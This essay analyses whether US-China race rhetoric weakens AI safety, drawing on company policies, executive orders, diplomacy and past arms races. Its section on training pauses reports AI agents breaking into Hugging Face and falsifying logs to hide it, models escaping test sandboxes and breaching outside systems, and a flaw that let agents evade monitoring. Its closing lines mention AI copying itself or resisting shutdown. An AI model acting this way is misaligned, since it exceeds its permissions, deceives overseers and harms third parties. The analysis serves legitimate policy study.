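OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and the safeguards each one requires. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower those requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that it wouldn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

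This reasoning makes some sense for misuse, because OpenAI's refusal to help with a cyberattack protects few people if anyone can get the same help from a competitor's model. It is weaker for accidents, because an OpenAI model that gets out of control does damage regardless of what other companies have released. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could also lower everyone's standards. OpenAI promised to remain more protective than the developer it was responding to, which limits how far its own standards could fall.

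A Chinese company could trigger the clause as easily as an American one. It may be more likely to, because the leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise that the company would pause development if it couldn't make its next models safe enough. Anthropic dropped that promise in the version of 24 February 2026, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This follows the same reasoning as Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead gives time for safety, but applies it to a company that may not have a lead.

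Anthropic rarely has a long lead, and the competitor that ends it is usually American. Its Claude Fable 5 ranked first on Epoch AI's index in July 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first in September. The best Chinese model was more than four months behind in July. Even if every Chinese developer had closed down that month, Anthropic would have been hardly any closer to meeting its condition for a pause. The policy is therefore good evidence that competition weakens safety promises, but poor evidence that talk about China does. Anthropic had another reason to drop the promise. Nobody knows how to prove that a very capable model is safe, so as Anthropic's models improved, the company became more likely to have to either stop or break its word.

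### The order Trump postponed

By the spring of 2026, banks and government officials were worried about how well new AI models, especially Anthropic's Mythos, could find weaknesses in software. The White House drafted an order under which developers would voluntarily show the government their most capable models before releasing them. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that they would do so 14 to 90 days before release. President Biden's 2023 order had gone further by compelling companies to share their safety test results, but Trump repealed it on his first day back in office.

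The White House invited leaders from five companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May. Lawfare reports that it cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

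This case fits the 2018 argument best because the person who made the decision gave the rival country as his reason, though he may have had others. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico story about David Sacks, who had reportedly indicated that he wouldn't oppose voluntary testing but later told Trump he feared it would work as a licensing system in practice. Sacks thinks regulation could make the United States fall behind in a possibly existential race with China, and that it would hurt American technology companies and delay the benefits of AI. All of these beliefs led him to the same advice, so outsiders can't tell which one persuaded Trump.

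Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. If the reports about the draft are right, the maximum review period fell from 90 days to 30. The objections, including the one about China, didn't stop the order, but they may have reduced testing by up to 60 days per model.

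Chinese models are about four to eight months behind American ones, so even after a 90-day wait, American models would usually still have been ahead at release. Developers could also have worked on their next models in the meantime. A long wait hurts a company much more when its competitor is American, because a company that volunteers its model for review could lose customers to one that doesn't. A compulsory review would remove that disadvantage, though Sacks would presumably have disliked it even more.

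### Laws in the United States, Europe and China

Congress has passed no major law on AI safety, but some states have. Governor Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed a milder bill a year later. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Illinois has passed a law too.

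State legislators kept passing safety laws while companies and the White House warned about China. But the laws in California and New York mostly require developers to disclose and report information, which delays a release very little, so they don't show that a state would accept a substantial slowdown.

The EU, by contrast, has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. They were due to take effect from August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. European officials wanted to make companies more competitive, which fits the 2018 argument, but the technical standards explaining how to comply weren't ready either. The delay also has little to do with the race to build the best model, since a bank's loan software isn't a frontier model and developers of general-purpose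 models have had separate duties since August 2025.

Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the public. New rules on AI that imitates human companions took effect in July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their customers' humanlike agents in response. These rules suggest that the Chinese government does not put speed above everything else.

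But the Chinese government would want to control what chatbots tell the public whether or not it was in a race. Its rules also apply mainly to public services. A company can train a powerful model and use it internally, so the rules slow down products more than research.

### Training pauses and a model held back

In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The agents falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

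OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of the month that it had stopped its external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting on 1 October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security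 overhaul* (2026).

METR and Redwood Research, another testing organisation, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents evade monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from 18 November, the company cited the model as one that needed more time to meet its safety standards. It accepted that its new requirements slow releases and said it now believes in training frontier models without live internet access.

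These cases rule out the strongest version of the 2018 argument, that a company which believes it is in a race never gives up speed for safety. Sam Altman had been warning American officials about a Chinese AGI project since 2017, and his company still stopped. But it stopped for only 11 days, about a twelfth of Kimi K3's lag on Epoch AI's index. A company gives up more by holding back a finished model, since a competitor can win customers in the meantime, though this needn't delay work on the next one.

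Pausing may also have been good for business, and a company that cared only about its own liability might have done the same. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and another large break-in could bring lawsuits or frighten customers away.

The pauses after the break-ins show caution, but haste may have contributed to the break-ins. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it shouldn't rely only on sandboxes, the restricted environments in which it tests models. A company in less of a hurry might have realized this before it ran hundreds of capable agents in one. It might also have made the same mistake, since engineers make mistakes even when they aren't rushed. It would help to know whether anyone at OpenAI asked for more time to prepare the test and was refused.

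### A call to slow down, and the Accord

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the AI industry to control the pace of development. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that leaders at OpenAI and Google also supported a coordinated slowdown. Trump saw AI leadership as a contest with China and refused to support one. He called the warnings about human survival "a hoax", The Straits Times reported, while the Chinese authorities called Amodei's essay "fearmongering" and accused American AI companies of "malicious competition".

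Beijing's reaction is some of the best evidence that rivalry gets in the way of cooperation on safety. Amodei's essay proposed that everyone slow down, but it also repeated his demand for tighter controls on selling chips to China. Chinese officials can easily see that combination as a way to make the American lead permanent. But the chip controls would give them a reason for suspicion even if no American ever spoke of a race.

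Fear of a rival doesn't always lead people to favour going faster. Amodei worried that Chinese companies might not slow down even if American ones did, but he still wanted American companies to be more careful.

On 29 September, less than three weeks after the essay, the chip company Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to control and audit their safety work in four layers. Gan notes that a company faces no penalty for breaking the promise and no limit on its speed.

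Competition with China may be why the Accord leaves out speed. That month Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Competition among the companies could also explain the omission, since any of them might have refused to sign a limit that could leave it behind the others. A few audits are also much easier to agree on than a speed limit, which would require six companies to settle on a maximum pace.

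### Talks with China

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in late September to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They also agreed to continue talks that the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, with the talks due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

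The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he described a narrower promise, that neither country would launch a major military operation without human involvement. Using a drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the broader promise but perhaps not the narrower one.

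The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is vaguer. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither that account nor Bessent's makes clear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in Shenzhen.

The alert channel isn't ready to use, as far as anyone outside the two governments can tell. Two days before the presidents met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on.

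Triolo thinks an AI agent breaking into a website in the other country would be a likely reason for an alert. Kyle Chan expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Smaller break-ins have already happened. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Triolo's threshold would have required a call to Beijing, but Chan's might not have.

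The talks suggest that the United States and China can cooperate on safety even in a race, though nothing agreed so far requires either country to slow down. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He thinks cooperation is harder because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

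Both governments also kept competing. The Commerce Department restricted China's access to rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and two Chinese ministries objected. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the chip dispute was still unresolved after the presidents met. Bessent saw no contradiction, saying that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that this had nothing to do with keeping humans in charge of military operations.

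### How safe military AI has to be

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and AI safety organisations have used a supposed arms race with China to justify lower standards for military AI. Those standards matter even when a human approves an attack, because that person still depends on the AI working. In older fields, engineers test a machine against an agreed limit on risk, but no comparable limit exists for AI. For nuclear power, Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in everyday life.

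Khlaaf and Myers West think AI developers have filled the gap by setting their own limits and changing the meaning of engineering terms such as "safety case". In engineering, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI now uses the term too, but by Khlaaf and Myers West's reasoning, its safety cases can't reassure the public much until someone else has decided how safe its systems must be.

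Khlaaf and Myers West support their argument mainly with documents, history and the definitions that companies use. This evidence is useful for showing how people justify lower standards, but it doesn't show how many unsafe systems armed forces have put into use. Their main historical example also shows that rivalry doesn't have to lower standards, since Starr developed his methods during a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. They point this out themselves because they think today's standards are lower partly because technologists have taken over decisions that used to involve elected representatives and regulators.

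### What developers publish about safety

Safety practice differs among developers in the same country, which suggests that competition between countries may not be the main influence on it. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, xAI and Meta in the United States and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, all got some form of D.

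The three best-graded companies were also among those racing hardest to build the most capable model. This doesn't mean that racing makes companies careful, because these companies also have more money for safety research, and customers and governments ask them more questions since their models are more dangerous if something goes wrong. None of the eight companies graded got above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than humans, and losing that control is the danger that worries critics of racing most.

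The index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, is a better guide to what outsiders can check than to how safe the models are, because its grades reward publishing information. Chinese companies publish less, and the institute has acknowledged that they also rely less on voluntary policies because the Chinese government already regulates them. A Chinese company could get a poor grade for not publishing a thorough safety report that it gave to a regulator, while an American company could publish an excellent policy and not follow it.

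Mistral wasn't among the eight companies in the index, so the index can't be used to compare Europe with the United States and China. Mistral has signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as have OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta refused, so American companies were split on this measure too. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

### Separating race talk from other pressures

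Trump cited American leadership in both May and September, but he made very different decisions. He postponed an order, signed it, refused a slowdown, signed the Accord and agreed to talks with Xi. His belief in a race stayed the same, so it can't explain why his decisions changed. The evidence of danger did change, as people learned what Mythos could do and then what OpenAI's agents had done. The measures also differed in how much they would slow American companies, and he accepted those that would barely slow them. His belief in a race may still have made him accept less each time than he otherwise would have.

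American companies would compete with one another even if nobody mentioned China. If a developer shortens its tests, readers can't tell from the published results whether it did so because of a Chinese model, an American one or a meeting with investors.

The pauses are just as hard to interpret, because nobody knows how long they would have lasted without a rival. OpenAI stopped for 11 days in September. If it would have stopped for 22 without competition from China, the public would still have seen a company putting safety first, with no way to tell that competition had shortened the pause.

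If companies published, for every model, the number of days between giving it to outside testers and releasing it, researchers could check whether testing became shorter after a competitor's launch, and whether Kimi K3 had as much effect as a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic. That would measure the effect of competitors, but not the effect of calling AI a race. For that, researchers would need the messages in which managers refused staff requests for more testing time, to see whether the managers mentioned China.

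## Earlier arms races and the risk of war

Earlier arms races are easier to study than the one in AI because governments have opened many of their files on them, while outsiders can't read AI managers' messages. In two well-documented cases, American leaders greatly overestimated a rival and kept building weapons after they learned the truth. Most analysts who have studied the question think a war between the United States and China over AI is unlikely. It would become more likely if leaders believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the other.

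### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, using a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American intelligence agencies didn't know how many such missiles the Soviets were building, so they estimated how many Soviet factories could build. Their August 1958 estimate, now declassified, was that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

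The missile gap favoured the United States. American spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Historians usually put the true number at four.

Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that the Soviets weren't ahead in missiles. Kennedy expanded the American programmes anyway, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. McNamara said that year that the country wouldn't have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. His explanation may be too kind to Kennedy's officials, who were also under pressure from an air force that wanted even more missiles.

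Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, and many historians think he did so partly to offset the American lead. The Soviet Union then built so many missiles at home that by about 1970 it had more land-based ones than the United States. Earlier American fear of a Soviet lead that did not exist at the time had probably helped to bring this about.

An error on the scale of the missile gap, 500 instead of four, could not happen today with released Chinese frontier models, because anyone can test them. The closest parallel would be a secret Chinese AGI programme, if one exists. Arguments about what China could do if it decided to race resemble the 1958 estimate of Soviet missiles, which was about what Soviet factories could produce.

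### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, grew out of fear that Germany would get one first. That fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and Germany had excellent physicists. But in 1942, as the Americans began building on an industrial scale, the German army concluded that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war. German scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

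In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having an atomic bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, described the discovery in his 1947 book *Alsos*. The Manhattan Project, which employed more than 100,000 people at the time of the discovery, didn't slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in December 1944 because the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left for that reason. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

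By late 1944 the project had other reasons to continue. The war with Japan wasn't over, the government had spent a huge amount of money, and some officials wanted the bomb for dealing with the Soviet Union. Rotblat recalled four decades later that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had told him in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Similarly, proof that China wasn't racing to AGI might do little to slow American companies, which also want customers and fear one another.

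The atomic bomb started a new race. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how Stalin knew about the American project from his spies, but turned the small Soviet project into a crash programme only after Hiroshima, when he saw what the weapon could do. This suggests that a dramatic American success in AI would do more to make China race than American speeches would.

### Satellites and the treaties of 1972

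Competition with the Soviet Union also had benefits. It produced the rockets that put weather satellites into orbit, as well as the spy satellites that disproved the missile gap. It also led both countries to put missiles on submarines, which are very hard to find, so neither could expect to destroy all the other's weapons in a surprise attack.

Satellites later made it possible to check arms-control agreements without sending inspectors. In 1972 the United States froze its land-based missile launchers at about 1,050, and the Soviet Union froze its own at about 1,600. They also signed a treaty that limited each country to two missile-defence sites, with 100 interceptors at each site.

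The freeze didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both countries added many more. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, James Fearon thinks the withdrawal contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop.

### Rushed work in structural biology

The effect of competition on how carefully people work is easier to measure in scientific research than in the Manhattan Project. Thousands of research teams do similar work under different amounts of competition, whereas nobody can rerun the Manhattan Project without a rival. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of molecules such as proteins. A team that spends more time on a structure can improve it, but a rival might publish first.

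The biologists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which gives each structure objective quality scores. Hill and Stein found that teams competed more over the structures with the most scientific potential, finished them faster, and produced lower-quality results.

Hill and Stein tested whether the most promising proteins had poorer structures because they were harder to study. They looked at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. These scientists should find a hard protein just as hard, but the link between a structure's potential and its poor quality was weaker in their work. That is fairly good evidence that competition lowers quality. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the poor structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

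These teams rushed even though losing wasn't a disaster. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish. They were also nearly 20% less likely to get into a top journal, according to iSchools, which adds that biologists greatly overestimated the risk of being beaten. In a survey, 877 of them put it at 27% on average.

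Exaggerated fear could make people rush more than the true risk justifies. As a hypothetical example, suppose a team's result loses a fifth of its value if a rival finishes first. If the team believes the risk of this is 27%, it expects to lose 5.4% of the value. If the true risk is 5%, the expected loss is 1%, so the team would sacrifice far too much quality for speed.

AI developers must also choose between testing a model longer and releasing it sooner, so competition probably pushes them in the same direction. The size of the effect in AI is harder to infer from biology. Poor quality isn't the same as danger, and other scientists can redo a bad structure. An AI company might be more careful than a biologist because its customers would notice a bad model, or less careful because much of the harm would fall on other people.

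### Three dangers of racing to AGI

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues named three dangers for a country that races to AGI or superintelligence. It could lose the race or trigger a war, or humans could lose control of the AI. Earlier arms races also carried the first two dangers, but the third is new.

The risk of losing is the weakest argument against racing, because a country that doesn't race might be even more likely to fall behind. The argument is stronger if China isn't racing now but would start if the United States did.

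Rendall and colleagues argue that losing control is more likely in a race because unsafe AGI is faster and easier to build than safe AGI. Racing would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to work together on safety. Even developers who try to be responsible will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one may decide for everybody. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would make that mistake.

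The evidence for this third danger is mostly argument and expert opinion. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers put the chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043 at 50% or higher. That shows the worry is common in the field, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to test it against.

### How a race could lead to war

Wars can start because both sides expect to win. Rendall and colleagues think AI makes this mistake easier, since AI systems are hard to count and tests of their abilities are often wrong. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its weapons. Fearon thinks the same uncertainty could discourage some attacks, because a general who suspects that hackers have got into his systems can't be sure that a complicated attack will work.

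AI could also leave leaders with less time to think, and a government that feared a sudden attack might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, "Dead Hand", to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. In September 1983, Soviet computers wrongly reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. An AI system trained to treat sensor data as reliable might not have recognized the small number as a sign of error.

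Several governments have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that all nuclear powers would keep that promise, especially weaker powers that felt they were losing ground.

Taiwan is the most likely place for a war between the United States and China, with or without AI. China claims the island, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. A war that shut those factories would slow AI development everywhere, but it would hurt American companies more than Chinese ones, because they buy far more of the best chips. The more American export controls limit China's access to those chips, the less China would lose from a shutdown. This might make an attack slightly more attractive to Beijing, though China also needs Taiwan's ordinary chips for its cars and electronics.

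Capturing Taiwan's chip factories would probably not give China the lead, because they depend on foreign equipment and on engineers who might leave or refuse to work. The dispute over Taiwan is also decades older than the competition over AI. Rendall and colleagues claim only that an AI race would add to existing tension and make a crisis more likely to become a war.

### Preventive attack

A country might attack a rival's AI programme to stop it from becoming too powerful. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the Perry World House and RAND collection, lists data centres, chip factories, power stations and researchers among the possible targets. The attacker could use missiles, hacking, sabotage or assassination.

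*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), considers three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low. Burdette and Demelash think a country is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one, so the most dangerous time might come after one country has gained that monopoly.

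The history of nuclear weapons is mostly reassuring about whether countries attack rivals to stop them from catching up. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and some American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build its own, but President Truman didn't. Declassified records, which the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson described in 2000, show that President Kennedy's officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963. President Johnson and his advisers decided against it in September 1964, a month before China's first test. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

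There are other reasons for restraint. Rendall and colleagues write that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and would find it hard to justify risking nuclear war over data centres that looked harmless. Hacking would be less risky, but it might not stop a large programme. Mueller adds that China might prefer to let the Americans get to AGI first and then copy them, which would make attacking American laboratories counterproductive.

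The risk of war depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. The newsletter Import AI, discussing RAND's research, notes that telling leaders how powerful AI could become may make an attack more likely. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says that uncertainty about AGI could either increase the pressure to attack or make leaders reluctant to take such a large risk.

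Predd and colleagues found that, in one of RAND's simulation exercises, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. The exercise didn't assign beliefs at random, so people who already favoured aggressive policies may also have been more likely to believe in a first-mover advantage. Still, the result suggests that telling leaders the winner will dominate the world could be more dangerous than telling them that AI is a competitive industry.

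### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of attack could prevent a race. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, no country would try to dominate the world with AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

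Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM, if it worked, would slow AI development in both countries, whereas a race speeds it up. But unlike a country with nuclear weapons, which can wait until it is attacked, a country relying on sabotage under MAIM has to decide that a rival's project has gone too far and then strike first. If it mistakes an ordinary commercial model for a dangerous project, it could start the conflict it wanted to prevent.

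*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what such a system would need. Each country would have to know which AI projects were forbidden, detect whether its rival was pursuing one, and be able and willing to stop it. AI laboratories would need enough security to keep out terrorists, but not so much that a rival government couldn't get in. Those conditions would be hard to maintain, especially if AI itself improved computer security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if sabotage became impossible, only the threat of missiles would remain.

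Cheap attacks cause a different problem, because they can be worth repeating even if each one will probably fail. Suppose a hacking attempt costs $10 million and has a 1% chance of ruining a $5 billion training run. The expected damage is $50 million, so a government that weighed only its own cost against that damage would keep trying. Mueller makes the general point that a small chance of success won't deter an attack that costs almost nothing. If the victim also couldn't tell who was responsible, it couldn't credibly threaten to retaliate.

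*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war in favour of mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would also make the AI industry more resilient and prepare the armed forces for a rival's AI. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whether AI advances quickly or slowly, without trying to win a race or hold back progress. A laboratory that can recover quickly from sabotage is a less tempting target, but that resilience also makes MAIM less effective, so a country can't fully pursue both strategies.

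### Could AGI defeat nuclear deterrence?

The fear that AGI would bring world domination assumes that its owner could overcome other countries' nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks this is very unlikely. A country with AGI would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or build an almost perfect defence against them.

An attacker trying to destroy the weapons would need thousands of steps to go right in an operation it could not test in advance. Suppose the attacker had to destroy 200 weapons and had an independent 99% chance of destroying each. It would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9% for each, there would be an 18% chance that at least one survived, and a single warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a city.

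The defender could also make the task harder with decoys, unpredictable movements or weapons hidden in the ocean. If AI made submarines easier to find at sea, a country could put them in large lakes. Even perfect missile defence wouldn't stop somebody from smuggling a bomb into a port.

Fearon uses North Korea to show how nuclear weapons can protect a weak country. Its population is about 7% of America's and its economy is tiny, but the United States can't safely invade it. AGI might make the American economy many times larger without changing that. He thinks a more serious danger is that AI will help terrorists make biological weapons, which the United States and China would both want to prevent.

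Rendall and colleagues reply that people can't set reliable limits on something much more intelligent than themselves. That is a fair warning about superintelligence, but Fearon's argument is stronger for the systems that come before it, which would still depend on ordinary factories, sensors and missiles. Even if Fearon is right, countries without nuclear weapons could still be at risk. AI could help China invade Taiwan, which has none, without threatening the nuclear balance between China and the United States.

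A false belief that AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence would still be dangerous. A government that expected to lose its nuclear weapons in a first strike might use them early in a crisis. Fearon acknowledges this risk and proposes making the weapons harder to destroy.

### Would reaching AGI sooner be safer?

Sarah Kreps thinks the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than AGI's arrival. She compares that period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's abilities and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

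She also thinks AGI could help prevent wars by predicting how a rival would react. Before ordering a blockade, for example, a president could use an AI system to simulate the blockade's effects on the other country's economy and politics. If both governments used similar methods, they might misunderstand each other less often. She acknowledges that they might also trust the same wrong answer.

Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can see test results, the amount of compute in use and other signs of a rival's progress. A race gives each country a reason to hide this information. In the same collection, Miles Brundage points out that companies used to hold finished models for months before release, but external testing now often lasts only days or weeks.

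The missile gap supports Kreps's view of the problem better than her solution. Uncertainty about Soviet missiles made the United States overreact, but better photographs ended that uncertainty. Building missiles faster wouldn't have helped Kennedy learn how many Khrushchev had.

### How AI differs from missiles

AI models are harder to monitor than missile silos, which satellites can photograph. Satellite images don't show what a model is able to do, and a government can copy a finished model to another building in minutes.

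Brundage suggests tracking computing power instead. Countries would show how they used most of their advanced chips, and inspectors would try to keep the unexplained share small. This could reveal a very large secret training run, but it would work less well if developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer chips.

AI is also mostly civilian, and the same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army. Checking that China wasn't using its models for weapons could require access to the business secrets of companies such as Alibaba. For these reasons, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same Perry World House and RAND collection, think ordinary arms control won't work. They propose that leading governments and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts, but an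 army would have good reasons to disguise its best systems.

The last difference is that AI might harm its owner without an enemy doing anything. Nuclear weapons carry some of this risk. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a declassified government report later concluded that a single switch had prevented one from exploding. But an AI system might also copy itself to other computers or try to stop people from turning it off, which a bomb can't do.

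If advanced AI could do that, a careless Chinese project would give the United States a reason to share its safety methods, but also another reason to sabotage the project. Beijing might not believe that safety was the motive.
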